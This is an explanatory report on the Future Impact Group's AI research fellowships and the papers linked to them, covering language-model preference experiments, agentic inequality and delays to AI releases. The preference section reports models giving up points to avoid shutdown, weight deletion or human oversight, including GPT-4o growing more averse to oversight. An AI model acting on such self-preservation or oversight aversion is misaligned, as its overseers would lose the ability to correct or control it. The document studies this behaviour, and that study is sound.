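# Future Impact Group: what its fellows published and where they went next

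## The Future Impact Group and how to tell what its fellowships produced

The Future Impact Group (FIG) runs part-time, remote research fellowships on artificial intelligence (AI). Its fellows work on AI policy, AI sentience (whether AI systems could have experiences that feel good or bad to them) and what FIG calls "philosophy for safe AI" (applying the tools of academic philosophy to questions about advanced AI). FIG recruits students and mid-career people, and pairs them with established researchers elsewhere.

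Suryansh Mehta set up the Future Impact Group (FIG) in 2023, after moving into AI safety from research on global health and development grants. Its managing director, Luke Dawes, is a former Australian diplomat who had taught AI governance for the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Both men give these accounts of themselves in *Our Vision for FIG*, an undated page on the group's website. They write that FIG's early projects ranged "from digital minds to global health". (Digital minds are computer systems that have, or might have, mental states that matter morally.) By the time they wrote the page, they had narrowed the programme to AI policy and philosophy for safe AI, with AI consciousness included in the philosophy strand. AI sentience became a separate strand by the winter of 2025.

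FIG's origins are harder to establish. According to The Org's *Suryansh Mehta*, an unsigned profile on a company-directory site, FIG started in August 2023 with five academic research groups under the name Oxford Future Impact Group. Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, also uses that name in its listing of a $219,133 grant, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended for a research mentorship programme in AI safety, AI policy "and other areas". The directory profile is the only source for the figure of five groups. The grant entry doesn't give a number of fellows, so it can't be used to calculate a cost per fellow or per paper.

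FIG was still running in 2026. The most recent call for fellows found in searches was the *FIG Fellowship with Yoshua Bengio*, which closed on 13 February 2026. It offered places on three projects with Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and senior staff of Mila, the AI research institute in Montreal. The projects covered insurance and liability for AI, the concentration of power through AI, and military AI. The grantmaker Longview Philanthropy wrote in its *Request for Proposals* for work on digital minds, which closed on 24 July 2026, that FIG would help review applications for Longview's career development fellowships and arrange networking for the recipients. FIG may have opened another round of its own since then, because it takes expressions of interest between rounds and a short call is easy to miss.

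### How a fellowship works

A project lead, an outside researcher, proposes each project and later supervises its fellows. FIG advertises the project, people apply to that specific project, and both FIG and the lead interview the candidates. According to the Future Impact Group's *Our Fellowship*, applications for the spring 2025 round opened on 13 February and closed on 8 March, interviews followed in late March, and the fellows started in April. The fellowship lasted 12 weeks, at 5 to 10 hours a week. FIG also calls its fellows "research associates".

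In a 2024 call for applicants on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Future Impact Group (FIG) listed project leads from Google DeepMind, the AI evaluation organisation METR, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, among others. The lead provides the research idea and the supervision. FIG finds the fellow, matches them with the lead, and keeps the work moving with coworking sessions, research sprints, guest speakers, career guidance and help when a project gets stuck. This division of labour matters a good deal when deciding who deserves credit for the results.

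So does the amount of time. At five to ten hours a week for 12 weeks, a fellowship takes 60 to 120 hours, equal to one and a half to three 40-hour weeks. The time commitment was higher in later rounds. The listing for the *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship*, whose deadline was 19 October 2025, gives 8 or more hours a week, and the one for the Bengio fellowship gives about 10 or more. Both listings are labelled as AI-written, so their figures deserve a little less trust than FIG's own.

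| Round | Hours a week | Hours over 12 weeks | Full-time weeks (40 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | 5–10 | 60–120 | 1.5–3 |
| Winter 2025 | 8 or more | 96 or more | 2.4 or more |
| Bengio fellowship, 2026 | about 10 or more | about 120 or more | about 3 or more |

Three weeks is very little time for a research paper. A fellow new to a subject could spend most of it reading, and meetings with the lead and FIG's events probably take some of it too. It is enough for a literature review or a blog post, but usually not for designing an experiment, collecting and analysing the data, and writing and revising a paper, unless the lead had done much of the thinking beforehand or the fellow kept working after the 12 weeks. A team of three fellows at 8 hours a week has more time, 288 hours or about seven full-time weeks, though some of that goes on coordinating part-time work, possibly across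 time zones. So when a finished paper carries FIG's name, it is reasonable to assume, unless there is evidence to the contrary, that a good part of the work came from outside the fellowship.

### What ties a paper to FIG

Fellows work on someone else's idea, often under someone else's institutional name, so a reader cannot identify their papers by subject or style. Something on the record has to connect a paper to the fellowship. These connections vary a lot in strength, so it helps to start with the strongest.

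The strongest evidence is a paper that lists a FIG fellow as an author. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), a study of preferences in language models by Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, is an example. The first author's affiliation reads "Future Impact Group (FIG) Fellow", and the other two authors are at Rethink Priorities, a think tank. Fellows describe their own affiliations, but co-authors who know who did what have put their names to the same paper, so the author list establishes that a fellow helped to write it. In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the work, which strengthens the case a little. It is unknown how much of the fellow's work took place within the 12 weeks.

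An acknowledgement is weaker evidence because "support" can mean many things. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) thanks FIG and the Cooperative AI Foundation for supporting the work, but none of its four authors gives FIG as an affiliation. The acknowledgement shows that FIG contributed something, but not whether it was money, a fellow's research time or organisational help. One of the authors might also have been a fellow and listed a different employer.

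Sometimes a paper doesn't mention FIG, but the organisation that supervised it does, for instance when a think tank labels a report on its website as a FIG project. Such a label is good evidence, because the organisation has first-hand knowledge and gains little by sharing credit for its own research. But people tend to label projects rather than individual texts, and a project can lead to several texts, only some of which a fellow worked on. The label may also not name the fellow.

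Here, a credited output is a paper, post or report that names FIG or that the supervising organisation labels as a FIG project. Other evidence helps show where to look, but it isn't enough to make something a credited output.

A fellow's statement on a CV or in a forum post is normally reliable about the fellowship itself, because FIG and the project lead could easily contradict a false one. It is much less reliable about results. People tend to announce a fellowship when they win it, while the team has provisional titles and a report it hopes to write, and many never post about how it turned out. A later statement that a particular paper came out of the fellowship is better evidence, although the person making it has an interest in claiming the connection.

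The last and weakest kind of evidence is a match between a publication and a project that FIG advertised when recruiting. This shows only that FIG looked for someone to do that sort of work. The lead may have found no suitable candidate, or the project may have changed direction or been abandoned partway through. Some advertised subjects are also so broad that a match is nearly worthless. In spring 2025, FIG advertised work on how the US executive branch should regulate AI, and many policy papers from that year would fit that description without having any connection to FIG.

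For the same reason, the project leads' other papers don't count. The leads were already publishing a lot before FIG approached them, and FIG chose them partly because of this, so counting everything they write would measure how well FIG recruits leads. Bengio, the most extreme example, publishes often and on many subjects, including the risks of advanced AI. A new Bengio paper on military AI would therefore be weak evidence of FIG's involvement unless it named the programme or a fellow. The same applies to papers by Elliott Thornley, a philosopher whom FIG identifies as a project lead in a photograph from its spring 2024 research residency.

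### Missed work and excess credit

Searches have turned up no central list of what FIG's fellows have published, though FIG may keep one privately or somewhere search engines don't reach. Without one, a reader has to assemble the record from author lists, acknowledgements and web pages, and will miss some publications.

Some of the missing work is secret by design. In its 2024 call the Future Impact Group wrote that participants had produced "confidential policy memos" to support meetings with American, European and Chinese cloud computing providers. If those memos were any good they may have mattered more than most papers, and no outsider can check. The same call mentions blog posts for think tanks, which may well have appeared under the think tank's name alone, and co-authored papers under consideration at NeurIPS and ICML, the two big machine-learning conferences. Both conferences review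 submissions anonymously, so a paper under review there has no affiliations or acknowledgements on the reviewers' copy. If the reviewers reject it and the authors give up, the public may never see it at all. (The call also has a line about job offers to alumni, which is a claim about careers and needs separate evidence.)

Other work is missed for more mundane reasons. A doctoral student who takes a FIG fellowship may list only the university as an affiliation, out of habit or because the university requires it. "FIG" is useless as a search term. Work from the first year may carry the Oxford name, and someone interested in AI would not think to look in the places where that year's global health projects appear. Some work from recent rounds may also not have come out yet. Fellows who joined Bengio's projects after the February 2026 deadline would have finished their 12 weeks in late spring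 at the earliest, and policy reports with several senior co-authors can take many months to publish.

For all these reasons, the number of credited outputs is a minimum for how many pieces of work FIG contributed to. It doesn't measure how much FIG contributed to each one, and the method can easily overstate that, mainly because a credit doesn't show how many of the hours spent on a paper fell within the fellowship. A paper may have been half written when the fellow arrived, or the fellow may have spent another six months on it unpaid, and the finished text will have the same line under the author's name either way. Papers also keep changing for a long time. *Agentic Inequality* first appeared in October 2025 and its current version is dated 28 August 2026, ten months later, while a fellowship lasts three months.

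Other funders also make it harder to tell what FIG's fellowships produced. Longview Philanthropy hoped its career development fellowships would attract, among others, participants in programmes "such as MATS or FIG" who wanted to keep working with their mentors. (MATS is a larger mentorship programme for AI safety research.) This is sensible to fund because the programmes are so short. But a fellow could start a project through FIG and finish it on a Longview stipend, and a reader who found FIG's name on the paper would have no way to divide the credit between FIG and Longview.

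Even a perfect division of the hours would not show FIG's counterfactual impact, the difference it made compared with what would have happened without it. A lead at a large laboratory or a funded think tank might have hired a student to do the same work, or done it alone a few months later. The fellow might have joined a rival programme and written something just as good. But a lead with no budget for an assistant might have dropped the idea, in which case the paper would not exist without 100 hours of a fellow's time. The author list would look the same in all these cases. Telling them apart would require asking the leads what they would have done otherwise, preferably before the fellows started, because gratitude for a finished paper could bias their answers.

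## Research on AI sentience and AI preferences

FIG's best-documented work on AI sentience is *Beyond Mimicry*, a November 2025 paper with the FIG fellow Luhan Mikaelson as first author. The co-authors work at Rethink Priorities, whose research group on the subject, the AI Cognition Initiative, marks the paper as a "FIG Project" in *Research Publications*, an undated list on its website. No other item on the list has that mark, although the group describes supervising FIG fellows on introspection, preferences and personality in AI systems.

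### A game with a penalty

Nobody can directly observe whether a language model feels anything, and asking it doesn't help much, because models learn from human writing how people talk about feelings. Another approach is to look at its choices. If an animal gives up food to avoid an electric shock, and gives up more to avoid a stronger one, that is some evidence that the shock is bad for it. Mikaelson and colleagues tested whether language models behave similarly by giving up points in a game to avoid a bad outcome for themselves, and whether they do so more often as the outcome gets worse.

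Mikaelson and colleagues were extending a 2024 study by Geoff Keeling, Winnie Street and colleagues, *Can LLMs Make Trade-offs Involving Stipulated Pain and Pleasure States?* In that study, a model picked 1, 2 or 3 and scored that many points. In one version the researchers told the model that picking 3 would also cause it pain, and in another that picking 2 would bring it pleasure. They gave the intensity either as a number from 1 to 10 or in words. Mikaelson and colleagues report that most models did more to avoid pain than to get pleasure. Claude 3.5 gave up points to avoid pain on both scales but did not give them up for pleasure. GPT-4o gave up points for pleasure on both scales, but to avoid pain only when the intensity was a number. Some models also treated "extremely mild" pain as severe, possibly because of the word "extremely".

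That last result suggested that models might be reacting to the vocabulary, so Mikaelson and colleagues kept the game but replaced pain and pleasure with six outcomes that could plausibly matter to an AI system. Five are penalties for picking 3: less computing power, the loss of recent capabilities such as web search, shutdown, human oversight, and a chance that the model's weights (the numbers set in training that define the model) will be deleted. The sixth, free time, is a reward for picking 2.

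The prompts contain an instruction to "select a number which maximizes" the model's points, followed by a penalty for a particular choice, for instance "an interval of human oversight" of a stated length for picking 3. The model must answer with a single digit. It can avoid the penalty by picking 2, which always earns it one point fewer.

Intensity runs from 0, where the outcome doesn't happen, to 10. The researchers ran each prompt 50 times at each of the 11 levels, in a fresh conversation each time, so each model gave 550 answers per outcome. Across eight models and six outcomes, that makes 26,400 answers.

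### Switch points

For each combination, Mikaelson and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how the probability of a yes-or-no result changes with some quantity. Here the result is whether the model picks 3, with probability p:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁ × intensity

A negative β₁ means the model picks 3 less often as the intensity rises. When p is one half, the left-hand side is zero, so the intensity is −β₀/β₁. At this switch point, the model is as likely to take the three points as to leave them.

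For GPT-4o threatened with deletion, they report a β₁ of −0.95 and a switch point of 3.89, which imply a β₀ of about 3.70. At intensity 0 the right-hand side is 3.70, a 98% chance of picking 3. At intensity 2 it is 1.80, or 86%, and at intensity 6 it is −2.00, or 12%. GPT-4o therefore took the points when deletion was unlikely and usually gave one up once the chance rose above about 40%. GPT-5's switch point for shutdown was 12.32, above the scale's maximum of 10, so it still usually picked 3 when threatened with the longest shutdown imaginable.

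Intensity had a statistically significant effect on choices in 23 of the 48 combinations (47.9%). With 550 answers, even a small effect can be significant, so the researchers also sorted the combinations by the size and shape of the change. They measured size with Cohen's d, which here is the difference between the average choice rates at low intensity (0–5) and high intensity (6–10), divided by the typical spread within those ranges.

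| Class | Requirements | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Significant, d above 0.8, gradual change in one direction | 1 (2.1%) |
| Threshold | Significant, d above 0.5, gradual change or one sharp switch | 4 (8.3%) |
| Weak | Significant, d above 0.2, any pattern | 17 (35.4%) |
| No trade-off | Everything else | 26 (54.2%) |

Mikaelson and colleagues count the adaptive and threshold classes as meaningful coherence, which together cover 5 of the 48 combinations (10.4%). The one adaptive case was Gemini 2.5 Pro facing a loss of capabilities. Three of the four threshold cases concerned deletion. In one, Claude Opus 4.1 gave up the points at any chance of deletion, and in another, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took them until the chance reached 50%.

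The paper has some careless errors. The introduction gives seven models and a coherence rate of 8.3%, but the abstract gives eight and 10.4%. Eight must be right, because the tables list eight models, and 48 combinations over six outcomes implies the same number. The tables also show that five of the 48 combinations are coherent, which is 10.4%. The text gives three significant effects for GPT-5, but the results table has four. The text also gives 15 significant switch points within the 0–10 range, but the table has 16. These errors don't affect the main result, but they suggest that the text and tables come from different drafts.

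### Whether incoherent choices mean absent preferences

Mikaelson and colleagues take the results to suggest that current AI systems "lack unified preference structures". The game doesn't support a conclusion that strong, mainly because of what falls into the two lower classes.

In 14 of the 26 "no trade-off" combinations, the model's choices didn't change between intensity 0 and intensity 10. A model may consistently take the points because it cares more about them than about anything on offer, because it is simply following the instruction to maximise them, or because it correctly doubts the threat. The researchers could not delete a commercial model's weights or give it time off, and they name this as the study's first limitation.

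A different problem is that many results in the "weak" class aren't weak. When GPT-4o faced a loss of capabilities, its rate of picking 3 moved by 90 percentage points (d = 3.43), but this counted as weak because the rate didn't fall steadily. The two higher classes require the rate to move in the same direction at every step between levels, with no allowance for chance. With 50 runs, a true rate of 50% will often come out anywhere between 43% and 57%, so a model with a sensible graded preference could easily fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only adaptive case, failed this requirement and dropped to weak in a variant of the game with ten runs per level, even though its β₁ hardly changed (from −0.72 to −0.73). The authors concede that the boundaries between classes are somewhat arbitrary.

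Still, some of the choices look senseless. The researchers included intensity 0 to check whether models respond to the outcome or just to the word. The published figures imply that GPT-4o had only about a 10% chance of picking 3 at shutdown intensity 0, where the prompt specifies no shutdown. The figure for free time is about the same, so GPT-4o usually gave up a point in exchange for no free time. No preference about shutdown or free time explains these choices, and they are better evidence for the researchers' view than the 10.4%.

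The capability prompt is also flawed. As printed in the appendix, it contains a threat of "capability restriction" but defines the scale as running from no shutdown to the longest shutdown imaginable. If the models received that wording, the study's only adaptive result came from a question that confused two of the six outcomes.

The variant with ten runs per level tested whether models avoid shutdown only because it would stop them from earning more points. The researchers added a line saying that this was the final round, so under that explanation the aversion should have disappeared. Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved much as before, and GPT-4o became more averse to oversight, with its switch point falling from 7.34 to 3.82. This is decent evidence against a purely strategic explanation for those two models. The researchers see partial support for the explanation in GPT-5, whose response to capability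 loss was no longer significant. But its β₁ only went from −0.20 to −0.16, and with a fifth of the data, an effect of that size could lose significance without any change in the model.

### Newer models and other methods

The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all well behind the current ones by late 2026. During a research sprint in August 2026, Jason Hung gave several of the same prompts to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) examines how far a model's ranking of 15 outcomes depends on the prompt format. Hung asked eight models about the outcomes in five formats, including the points game.

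The differences between models' rankings depend heavily on the format. Of the variation that distinguished one model's ranking from another's, 87.6% changed with the format, compared with an average of 27.8% in simulated data with no format effect. The points game and a choice between two described outcomes produced rankings with essentially no correlation (0.01). Human oversight was the only outcome on which differences between models held up well across formats. Hung found no stable difference between models on deletion, where Mikaelson and colleagues found most of their threshold cases, so the contrast between Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 may well be an effect of the points game.

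Hung points out that this doesn't show that models are indifferent to deletion. A preference that all of them shared wouldn't appear in that measure. Hung also had to leave three of the eight models, including Claude, out of the main analysis because too many of their answers were unusable. He planned to check whether the 10.4% coherence rate holds for newer models but didn't finish. Searches found no replication of the figure.

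In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) found incoherence in newer models with a different test. They wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from least to most desirable, and had models choose between each version and the same 30 alternatives. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. GPT-5.4 met that standard in 41.3% of cases, rising to 58.6% when it could reason before answering. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better both with and without reasoning. Most of the outcomes didn't concern the model itself, and the standard is about as strict as the one in *Beyond Mimicry*. But the gain from reasoning is a reason to be cautious about results from a game that allows only a single digit as the answer.

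A third approach, in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026), tests models' preferences without describing outcomes. Berg and Kaiser compared a model's internal activity on passages about pleasant and unpleasant states, and extracted a pattern that separates the two. They then had models write about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7", and added the pattern to the model's activity for one of them. Next, they removed the pattern and asked the model where it wanted to continue. In the strictest version, the text in the model's context was identical in all conditions, and only its stored intermediate calculations differed. Five of the seven models still tended to prefer a place with a positive pattern and avoid one with a negative pattern.

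This looks more like a preference than anything in the points game, but Berg and Kaiser found that the effect was about as large when the passages described somebody else's visit. The model may have stored that the place is good without any record of having felt good there. They also mention *The Pain Axis* (2026), a study of 25 open-weight models that is in some tension with their result. It found a pain-related pattern that responded to harm aimed at the model but not to harm aimed at the user.

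In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson and colleagues suggested that safety training might be disrupting the models' preferences, and that testing versions from before that training could reveal their underlying preferences. Berg and Kaiser compared training stages in one model family and found that the effect was nearly absent at the start. It emerged mainly in a late stage that trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. In that family, training seems to have created the preference-like behaviour.

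### Jeff Sebo's projects at New York University

In early 2026, New York University's Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy, which the philosopher Jeff Sebo directs, had three FIG projects under way, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude’s Constitution*. They covered research ethics for digital minds, their individuation (what counts as one mind) and embodiment.

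The fellow Fırat Akova had already published on the moral and legal status of artificially sentient beings. By his own account, his main task was the research ethics framework, which would adapt principles from research on humans and animals for use before anyone knows whether digital minds exist. He expected the work to end in a public report with practical recommendations. *Beyond Mimicry* shows why such a framework might be useful. Its authors told models that their weights might be deleted, while noting that some AI welfare researchers advise against threatening models or making them promises nobody will keep. They justified this by the very low probability that current models are sentient, and a framework would have to specify how low that probability must be.

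The interpretation of the same experiments depends on individuation, or what counts as a single AI mind. The 550 answers that make up one model's "preference" came from 550 separate conversations, none with any memory of the others. Contradictory answers are a sign of incoherence if the model is what has preferences, but if each conversation is a separate mind, they may be no stranger than disagreement among 550 people. The embodiment project is about whether an AI system could have a body in some meaningful sense without a biological one. The answer would affect whether AI systems can have feelings at all under some theories that tie emotion closely to the state of the body.

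Searches in late 2026 turned up no report from any of the three projects. In June, *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, by Will, Mitch and colleagues, covered the centre's recent work, including a summit and a talk by Sebo, but mentioned no report, only that FIG was still supporting fellows on digital sentience. A report may be in peer review, or published under a title that doesn't mention FIG. Work from FIG's other sentience mentors that year may also still be unpublished. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, those mentors came from Anthropic, Oxford and the AI welfare organisation Eleos, among others.

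### The spring 2025 projects

For spring 2025, FIG advertised sentience projects with six leads. Four of them (Butlin, Saad, Caviola and Mogensen) were then at the Global Priorities Institute in Oxford.

| Project lead | Subject | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Patrick Butlin | How agency affects moral status | Literature summary of 8–15 pages |
| Patrick Butlin | Experiments on AI preferences | Detailed plans for experiments |
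| Brad Saad | Whether and how AI systems matter morally | Forum post or original research |
| Derek Shiller | The Digital Consciousness Model | Literature reports and tests of mental faculties |
| Lucius Caviola | Public views on AI sentience and rights | Online surveys and a report |
| Andreas Mogensen | Moral standing and emotion in AI systems | Possibly co-authored papers |
| Leonard Dung | AI moral status and safety | Ideally a paper or forum post |

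Searches found no publication that credits FIG or a fellow for any of these projects. *Beyond Mimicry* is the nearest match because Shiller supervised it, but its subject is closer to Butlin's second project than to Shiller's own, so matching papers to adverts by subject would have attributed it to the wrong lead. If Mikaelson joined in the spring round, much of the work came after the fellowship would have ended, since Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 about three months later, at the end of September 2025.

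The Digital Consciousness Model, Shiller's advertised project, led to a report in January 2026. The report estimates how likely various systems are to be conscious, using more than 200 indicators drawn from 13 theories of consciousness. Language models scored well above a 1960s chatbot and far below humans. The AI Cognition Initiative lists six authors and doesn't mark the report as a FIG project, although it does mark *Beyond Mimicry* as one on the same page. Two of the six, Chris Percy and Adrià Moret, were collaborators from outside the team, but the listing doesn't connect them with FIG. This is fairly good evidence that Rethink Priorities doesn't regard the report as FIG's. The report may still credit fellows for reviewing literature, which was the job FIG advertised, but this is unconfirmed.

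Two other publications fit the adverts well but don't count as credited outputs. FIG told applicants that Butlin's experiment plans would feed into a paper surveying open empirical questions in AI welfare. In July 2026 Butlin, Saad, Sebo and five others published *Studying AI Welfare Empirically*, which sounds very much like that paper. In the second publication, a 2025 study, Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared what language models say they prefer with what the models choose in a virtual environment, and found that the two often agree. Dung listed measuring the wellbeing of AI systems as a topic for fellows. But the abstract, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *New experimental paper on LLM welfare*, doesn't mention FIG, and Dung works on such questions anyway.

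Some of the spring projects could have gone well without producing anything public. Butlin wanted summaries for his own research and offered co-authorship only for exceptional work. Dung planned for fellows to read for two months and start writing in the third, with the paper to be finished after the fellowship.

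## Research on AI agents, policy and decision theory

*Agentic Inequality* is the easiest FIG project to follow from advert to paper. It examines what happens when some people have better AI agents than others, or more of them. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision, for instance by finding flights, comparing them and booking one. FIG advertised the project under that title in spring 2025, with Lewis Hammond, co-director of the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind as leads. They hoped for a paper and a blog post, but warned that the project was "relatively under-specified" and best suited to people with research experience.

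That round's fellows started in April 2025, and the paper appeared in October. Hammond and Gabriel wrote it with Matthew Sharp of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and Omer Bilgin of the University of Oxford. The paper almost certainly came out of the FIG project, because its title and both leads match the advert. It also acknowledges FIG's support, though that alone would be fairly weak evidence. Sharp and Bilgin are the most likely fellows, although the paper doesn't identify them as such.

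The advert described a concern that stronger or more numerous agents could persuade, out-negotiate or exploit weaker ones, so that "might makes right". The finished paper kept strength and number as two dimensions of inequality, called quality and quantity, and added a third, availability, which is whether a person can use an agent at all.

### Availability, quality and quantity

Sharp and colleagues split availability into two layers. An agent is structurally available if somebody offers it, the law permits it and the infrastructure for it exists. It is accessible if a person can also afford it, understand it and use it in their own language. A language model needs other software around it to plan and act, and only a few providers have good versions of that software, so access to a model isn't enough.

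An agent's quality covers its core intelligence, speed, reliability, use of tools and disposition. The authors expect intelligence and tool use to matter most for inequality. Intelligence determines which hard tasks an agent can do, and tool use determines whether it can act or only advise. Cheaper models might narrow the gap in intelligence without closing the gap in tool use, because the owners of databases and payment systems would still decide whose agents may connect. The best disposition depends on the job, as an aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation but badly in customer service.

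The number of agents matters because several agents can try different approaches at once. A group of limited agents may beat a single better one, particularly if they run on different models or have different tools. Near-identical copies mostly duplicate each other's work, so ten copies of a cheap agent aren't a dependable substitute for one good agent.

An invented example shows how the dimensions interact. Suppose a broadband company would accept £30 a month and a customer would pay up to £50. Any price in between suits both, and haggling decides how they split the £20 difference. A customer with no agent haggles with the company's agent, loses patience and pays £46. A second customer uses a free AI agent, which can't look up rival prices and acts on a false claim that the offer ends tonight, and pays £42. A third uses a premium agent that can look up those prices, and pays £36. A fourth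 uses a dozen premium agents to bargain with twelve companies at once, and pays £32. The first customer pays £168 a year more than the fourth for the same service.

If the company has 100,000 customers, a better agent that raises the average price by £1 a month brings in £1.2 million a year but costs each customer only £12. So the company has far more reason to invest in its agent than any customer has. It also learns from every negotiation. The paper describes a similar cycle at large firms, whose data improve their agents, which then attract more users and bring in more data. But a business that sells agents to consumers could combine their small stakes in the same way. Sharp and colleagues take this possibility seriously, and describe cheap consumer agents that compare prices, flag deceptive offers and negotiate for their users.

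### Whether the inequality is new

Sharp and colleagues give two reasons why agents differ from earlier digital divides, such as unequal access to the internet. One is delegation at scale, because someone with many agents is more like a manager with a large staff, while someone with a faster connection still has to do the work. The other is direct competition between agents, which could decide contests that used to depend on how people chose to deal with each other.

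Rich people and companies have always had delegates, including lawyers, brokers and personal assistants. The authors acknowledge that societies tolerate large gaps in access to such experts, and they leave open whether agents call for a stricter standard. The biggest change is the price of an extra delegate. A second lawyer costs about as much as the first, but a second copy of an agent costs only the computing power to run it. This helps companies that can now run thousands of agents, as well as people who could never afford a lawyer. Which group benefits more is an empirical question.

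The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment, so it can't answer the question. It draws on studies by others, some of which find that AI raises productivity most among less experienced workers. The authors doubt that this levelling effect would persist with agents, because the people in those studies used AI as a tool, whereas agents run a whole process. The doubt is fair, but it leaves little direct evidence for either the hopeful or the gloomy prediction.

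Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, they argue that a person's agent should normally be allowed to use any website the person may use, and that websites should restrict agents only to prevent concrete harms. They discuss agentic inequality as an objection to this proposal and accept that it is a concern, but call it "an open question" whether it is more troubling than existing kinds of inequality. They also expect agents to weaken online platforms' power over their users.

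That reply is about the gap between platforms and users, but much of the objection concerns the gap between users with good agents and users with poor ones, which agents could easily widen even while narrowing the first. In the broadband example, opening every company's website to agents would help the customer with a free agent, but would probably help more if the customer had twelve premium ones. Pattison and colleagues mention two possible remedies, a baseline service for everyone and credentials that let agents deal only with others of similar ability. The credentials would do little for a broadband customer unless the law also made the company use a weaker agent.

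The two papers also differ on how far agents have developed. In their August 2026 revision, Sharp and colleagues still write that agents aren't yet widely deployed, which leaves time to shape how people use them. Pattison and colleagues think that agents became able to do many new online tasks in late 2025, and that the main obstacles are now laws, terms of service and blocking by websites. If they are right, the availability of agents depends more on who is allowed to block them than on who can build them, and there is less time to shape their use than Sharp and colleagues suppose.

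Pattison and colleagues also cite *Agentic Inequality* among their sources for "early evidence" that weaker agents predictably lose in negotiations. The paper contains arguments and references to other studies but no such evidence of its own, so the citation is a small mistake. It also isn't a sign of much wider influence, because two of the authors who cite the paper, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar, had given feedback on it and are thanked in its acknowledgements.

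### What the authors want researchers to study

Sharp and colleagues end by proposing five research programmes, the first on measurement. They suggest tracking the use of agents by income and region, comparing free and premium agents on the same tests, and pitting stronger agents against weaker ones in controlled conditions. The last experiment would test the worry in FIG's original advert, which the project left unresolved.

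The other programmes cover which gaps are unfair, how to design the infrastructure that agents rely on, what governments should provide, and how the law should treat people who lose out to a better agent. The most distinctive proposal, "universal basic agency", borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a primary good, which is something people need whatever else they want from life. If agents are such a good, justice requires that everyone can use an adequate one, even if some people have better agents or more of them.

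A guaranteed minimum suits some uses much better than others. A decent public agent could help people to claim benefits, because filling in a form doesn't involve competing with another agent. In the haggling example, a customer's agent could be excellent by any fixed standard and still lose to a company with a better one. The minimum would have to rise every time the company improved its agent, or the law would have to limit what the company's agent may do. The authors' separate programme on regulating gaps in quality and quantity could include either measure, but they don't propose a rule.

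### Delays to AI releases in the UK and EU

Another advert from spring 2025 closely matches a later publication, but the connection with FIG is much weaker. Markus Anderljung of GovAI wanted a fellow to find out whether companies were releasing AI models later in the UK and EU than in the US, or not releasing them there at all. According to FIG, the fellow would establish the release dates, identify the causes of any delays and recommend action for regulators.

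GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* addresses the same question. Its dataset covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. That is about 41 and 26 cases, which add up to nearly the report's total of 68, so a model delayed in both places apparently counts twice.

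GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, with three unexplained. Figueiredo (2026) reported on 29 June, in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, that the main obstacle was data protection law. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period and weren't yet enforceable.

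The dates are probably more reliable than the causes, which GovAI inferred from public sources. A company whose product isn't ready has some reason to blame regulators in public, and the advert listed "strategic lobbying" among the explanations for the fellow to consider.

The report isn't a credited FIG output on the evidence so far, because GovAI's summary doesn't name the authors or mention FIG. A fellow may still have started the dataset, and the full report may thank a fellow. But the data extend about ten months past the date when a 12-week fellowship starting in April 2025 would have ended, so some of the work must have been done by other people or in unpaid overtime.

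### What the other leads promised

The results in this table are the ones that leads hoped for when FIG was recruiting.

| Project | Lead's organisation | Planned result |
|---|---|---|
| International if-then commitments | Safe AI Forum | Blog post in the first month, paper by week 12 |
| Research agenda for AI risk management | Oxford Martin School | Published agenda |
| Economic policy after AGI | Convergence Analysis | A paper by the fellow in about 12 weeks |
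| US executive branch playbook for AGI | AI Futures Project | Full report in 3–6 months |
| Lessons from algorithmic trading | Cooperative AI Foundation | Short report, leading to a paper, post or briefing |
| Definition of cooperative intelligence | Cooperative AI Foundation | Paper or technical report |
| Telling threats from offers | Cooperative AI Foundation | Conference paper |

Some of these plans were ambitious for a part-time fellowship. Several AI companies have made if-then commitments, which are promises to take a precaution if AI reaches some dangerous ability. The Safe AI Forum wanted fellows to judge whether such commitments could work between states, set design criteria and write sample commitments for different risks, all in 12 weeks. Convergence Analysis wanted fellows to "independently publish" a paper on a concrete policy for an economy with artificial general intelligence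 (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities across most tasks, so the paper could easily carry neither Convergence's name nor FIG's.

The Oxford Martin School's project team already had an outline and a sample section of its agenda, and planned to circulate the first sections by March and publish in April. Fellows didn't start until April, so either the plan slipped or they arrived when the work was nearly finished. An agenda published on schedule would therefore be poor evidence of what the fellows contributed.

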